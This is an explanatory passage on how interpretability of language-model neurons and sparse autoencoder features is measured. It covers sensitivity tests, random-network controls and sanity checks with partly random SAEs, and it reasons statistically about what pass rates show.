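The new test is strict in that it counts any activation above zero as firing. A faint response to an unrelated word counts as much as a strong one, so some of these descriptions may fail only on weak activations.

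The researchers then tested whether the model uses these neurons as their descriptions suggest. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons carry the year, copying in their values from a run on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks, neurons with high-scoring descriptions had about as much effect as random ones. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words did much better, but the researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough. The descriptions may still be accurate, since a neuron can track years accurately while hundreds of others carry the same information.

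### Similar texts that don't activate the feature

A list of texts that activate a unit can't show which similar texts fail to activate it, a weakness Elhage and colleagues acknowledged in their own experiment. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) introduced a test for this problem in SAE features.

For each feature, a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, was given 15 short texts that activate the feature, ten of them from its strongest activations, and wrote ten new texts like these. If the originals all mention watermelons, for instance, the new ones should too. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new texts that activate it. The method doesn't use a written description of the feature, so a badly worded one can't lower the result.

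Tian and colleagues drew 10,000 features at random from a dictionary of one million for Gemma 2 2B. They kept the 2,061 features that fired at least 15 times in two million tokens and still responded to most of their own texts after those texts were shortened. Of these, 1,347 had an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, but 82 of those had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less. Requiring a sensitivity above 0.5 as well as the high score lowers the share of the 2,061 features that pass from 65% to 61%.

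The researchers conclude that "many interpretable features have poor sensitivity", but only 6% of the high-scoring features have a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and only 23 (under 2%) have one of 0.2 or less. The stricter test makes much less difference here than it did for neurons in GPT-2 XL, but the two tests aren't equivalent. This one checks whether features respond to similar text, but not whether they also respond to unrelated text, and 79% of the features drawn were excluded before it. The exclusions may favour simple features, because a feature that depends on a long context is likely to stop firing when its texts are shortened.

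The failures seem to be real. In a blind check, people rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its original examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it.

Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in dictionaries of a million. One possible cause is what earlier researchers called feature absorption. For example, a feature for mathematics might stop firing on algebra once the dictionary has a separate feature for algebra. The mathematics feature would still look clear from the examples that activate it.

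### What passes in a random network

Sparse autoencoders can also find interpretable features in networks that have learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of every weight matrix in their one-layer transformer, which kept the individual weights but destroyed their learned arrangement. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the shuffled network's activations.

Many of the shuffled network's features fired on a single token, such as "file", "nature" or a full stop. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of broad categories such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't find interpretations that made much sense. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone does. They didn't report what share of its features were interpretable, so their experiment can't be used to adjust a base rate.

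Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made a similar comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the ordinary models, on the same models before training, and on versions with their weights replaced by random numbers of a similar size. They drew 100 features at random from each SAE. A language model described these features and scored them by fuzzing, which tests whether a judge can recognise the tokens that activate a feature.

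In many settings, the features of the random models scored about as well as those of the trained ones. The gap was wider for the smallest models than for the largest. Heap and colleagues compare overall scores without setting a pass mark, so their results are evidence that a control share could be high, but they don't measure it.

They also tested a trained model in which they gave every token a new random embedding (the list of numbers that represents it at the input) each time it appeared. Its features scored close to chance, which helps explain why the random models scored high. In a random network, the word "file" still produces the same input numbers every time, and the random layers turn these into other numbers that also depend on the word. An SAE can learn to recognise these later numbers, but not if the embedding changes at every occurrence.

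The trained and random models did have different kinds of features. In trained models, feature activations were spread more widely over different tokens in later layers. In random models, the spread was usually lower and didn't grow with depth, so most of their features probably respond to one or a few tokens. The fuzzing scores didn't reflect this difference, because a judge can recognise a marked token such as "file" at least as easily as an abstract theme.

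Language may be unusually favourable to random networks, since a single word already has meaning. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study of chess models, in which SAEs recovered considerably more meaningful structure from models trained on games than from random ones.

### A difference of 20 points

Suppose judges pass 70% of features from a trained model and 50% from a random control. With 100 features from each, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 7 to 33 points, so training probably raised the share. With 30 from each, it runs from about −4 to 44, so there might be no difference.

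It is tempting to subtract and conclude that only 20% of the trained model's features are interpretable. That would be a mistake even if every pass in the control were an error. In that case, the judges pass half of all meaningless features. If they also pass every interpretable one, and the true share is s, then

s + 0.5(1 − s) = 0.7,

so s is 40%.

The control features that pass may also have been judged correctly. A feature that fires on every "file" and on nothing else is interpretable by any ordinary criterion, whatever network it comes from. Heap and colleagues suggest that an SAE might faithfully interpret the simple computation that a random network performs. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) cite the same result as evidence that SAEs find "spurious features". Calling the features spurious is fair if they are supposed to show something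 the model learned, but their descriptions can still be accurate.

If the control's features really are interpretable, then 70% is still the correct share for the trained model. Given the control, that share would show that people can understand most of the dictionary, but not that the dictionary has uncovered what the model learned. The 20-point difference doesn't measure how much it has uncovered either, because the features that pass in the trained model may be of different kinds from those that pass in the control. The table gives one way these invented shares could arise.

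| Features that pass | Trained model | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to one token in any context | 10% | 45% |
| Respond to a topic or other context | 60% | 5% |
| Total | 70% | 50% |

Here the totals differ by 20 points, but the share of features that respond to context differs by 55 points. That share could also differ greatly between samples with equal totals. Recording the kind of feature along with the verdict, as Dunefsky and colleagues' judges did informally, shows such differences and takes very little extra time.

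A criterion could also require that a feature has a sensible effect on the model's output. Bricken and colleagues trained their dictionary only on activations, without using the later weights. They argue that any match between the tokens a feature promotes and the texts that activate it must therefore come from the model. In a random network, the later weights are random too, so such matches should be rare. But their rubric gives this test only 3 of its 14 points, so a perfect "file" detector in a random network could still pass easily with 11.

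### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data made from known directions. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each data point from about 20 of them. They trained four types of SAE on this data, each with 3,200 features and about 20 active at a time, and checked how many of the original directions the SAEs had found.

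When some directions appeared much more often than others, as in real models, the SAEs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. But three of the four types recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered three out of 3,200.

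Nobody could judge these features for interpretability, since the directions don't stand for anything. The experiment is instead relevant to the claim that a dictionary which reconstructs activations well has found the features the model uses.

The researchers then trained SAEs on a real trained model, Gemma-2-2B, while holding some parts of the SAEs at or near random values. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature fires, and its decoder contains the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. In one baseline, every decoder direction had to stay close to its random starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). In another, the encoder's directions stayed completely random, and training could change only the level at which each feature fired and what it added to the reconstruction.

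The researchers drew 200 live features at random from each SAE. A language model described each feature from up to 15 of its top activating texts. The researchers then scored the description by detection, which measures how accurately the description can be used to tell which texts activate the feature. They used 100 texts, half of which activated it, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. For BatchTopK, the average accuracy was 0.90 with ordinary training and 0.88 with the restricted decoder.

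The restricted decoder is a weak control for interpretability. Judges assess a feature by the texts on which it fires, which depend on the encoder, and training could still change the encoder freely. The decoder directions weren't very random either. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true feature has almost no chance of lying within the permitted range of any decoder direction. A close match is therefore very unlikely, but a decoder direction could still reach a similarity of about 0.6 to the feature, far more than two random directions would usually have in a space of 2,304 dimensions.

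The random encoder is a better control because it randomises what makes each feature fire. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues don't give the same share for the ordinary SAE, but its features scored 0.90 on average. Even if every feature above 0.7 had scored the maximum of 1 and the rest had scored exactly 0.7, two thirds would have had to be above 0.7 to produce that average. Ordinary training therefore raises the share by at least about 37 percentage points.

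That is a large gap, but 30% is also high for features whose firing depends on random directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues' explanation for BERT may apply here too, since a random direction in a trained model can pick out a cluster of similar texts. If so, the 30% reflects both the judge's errors and how the trained model arranges its activations, and treating all of it as error would be too pessimistic. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".
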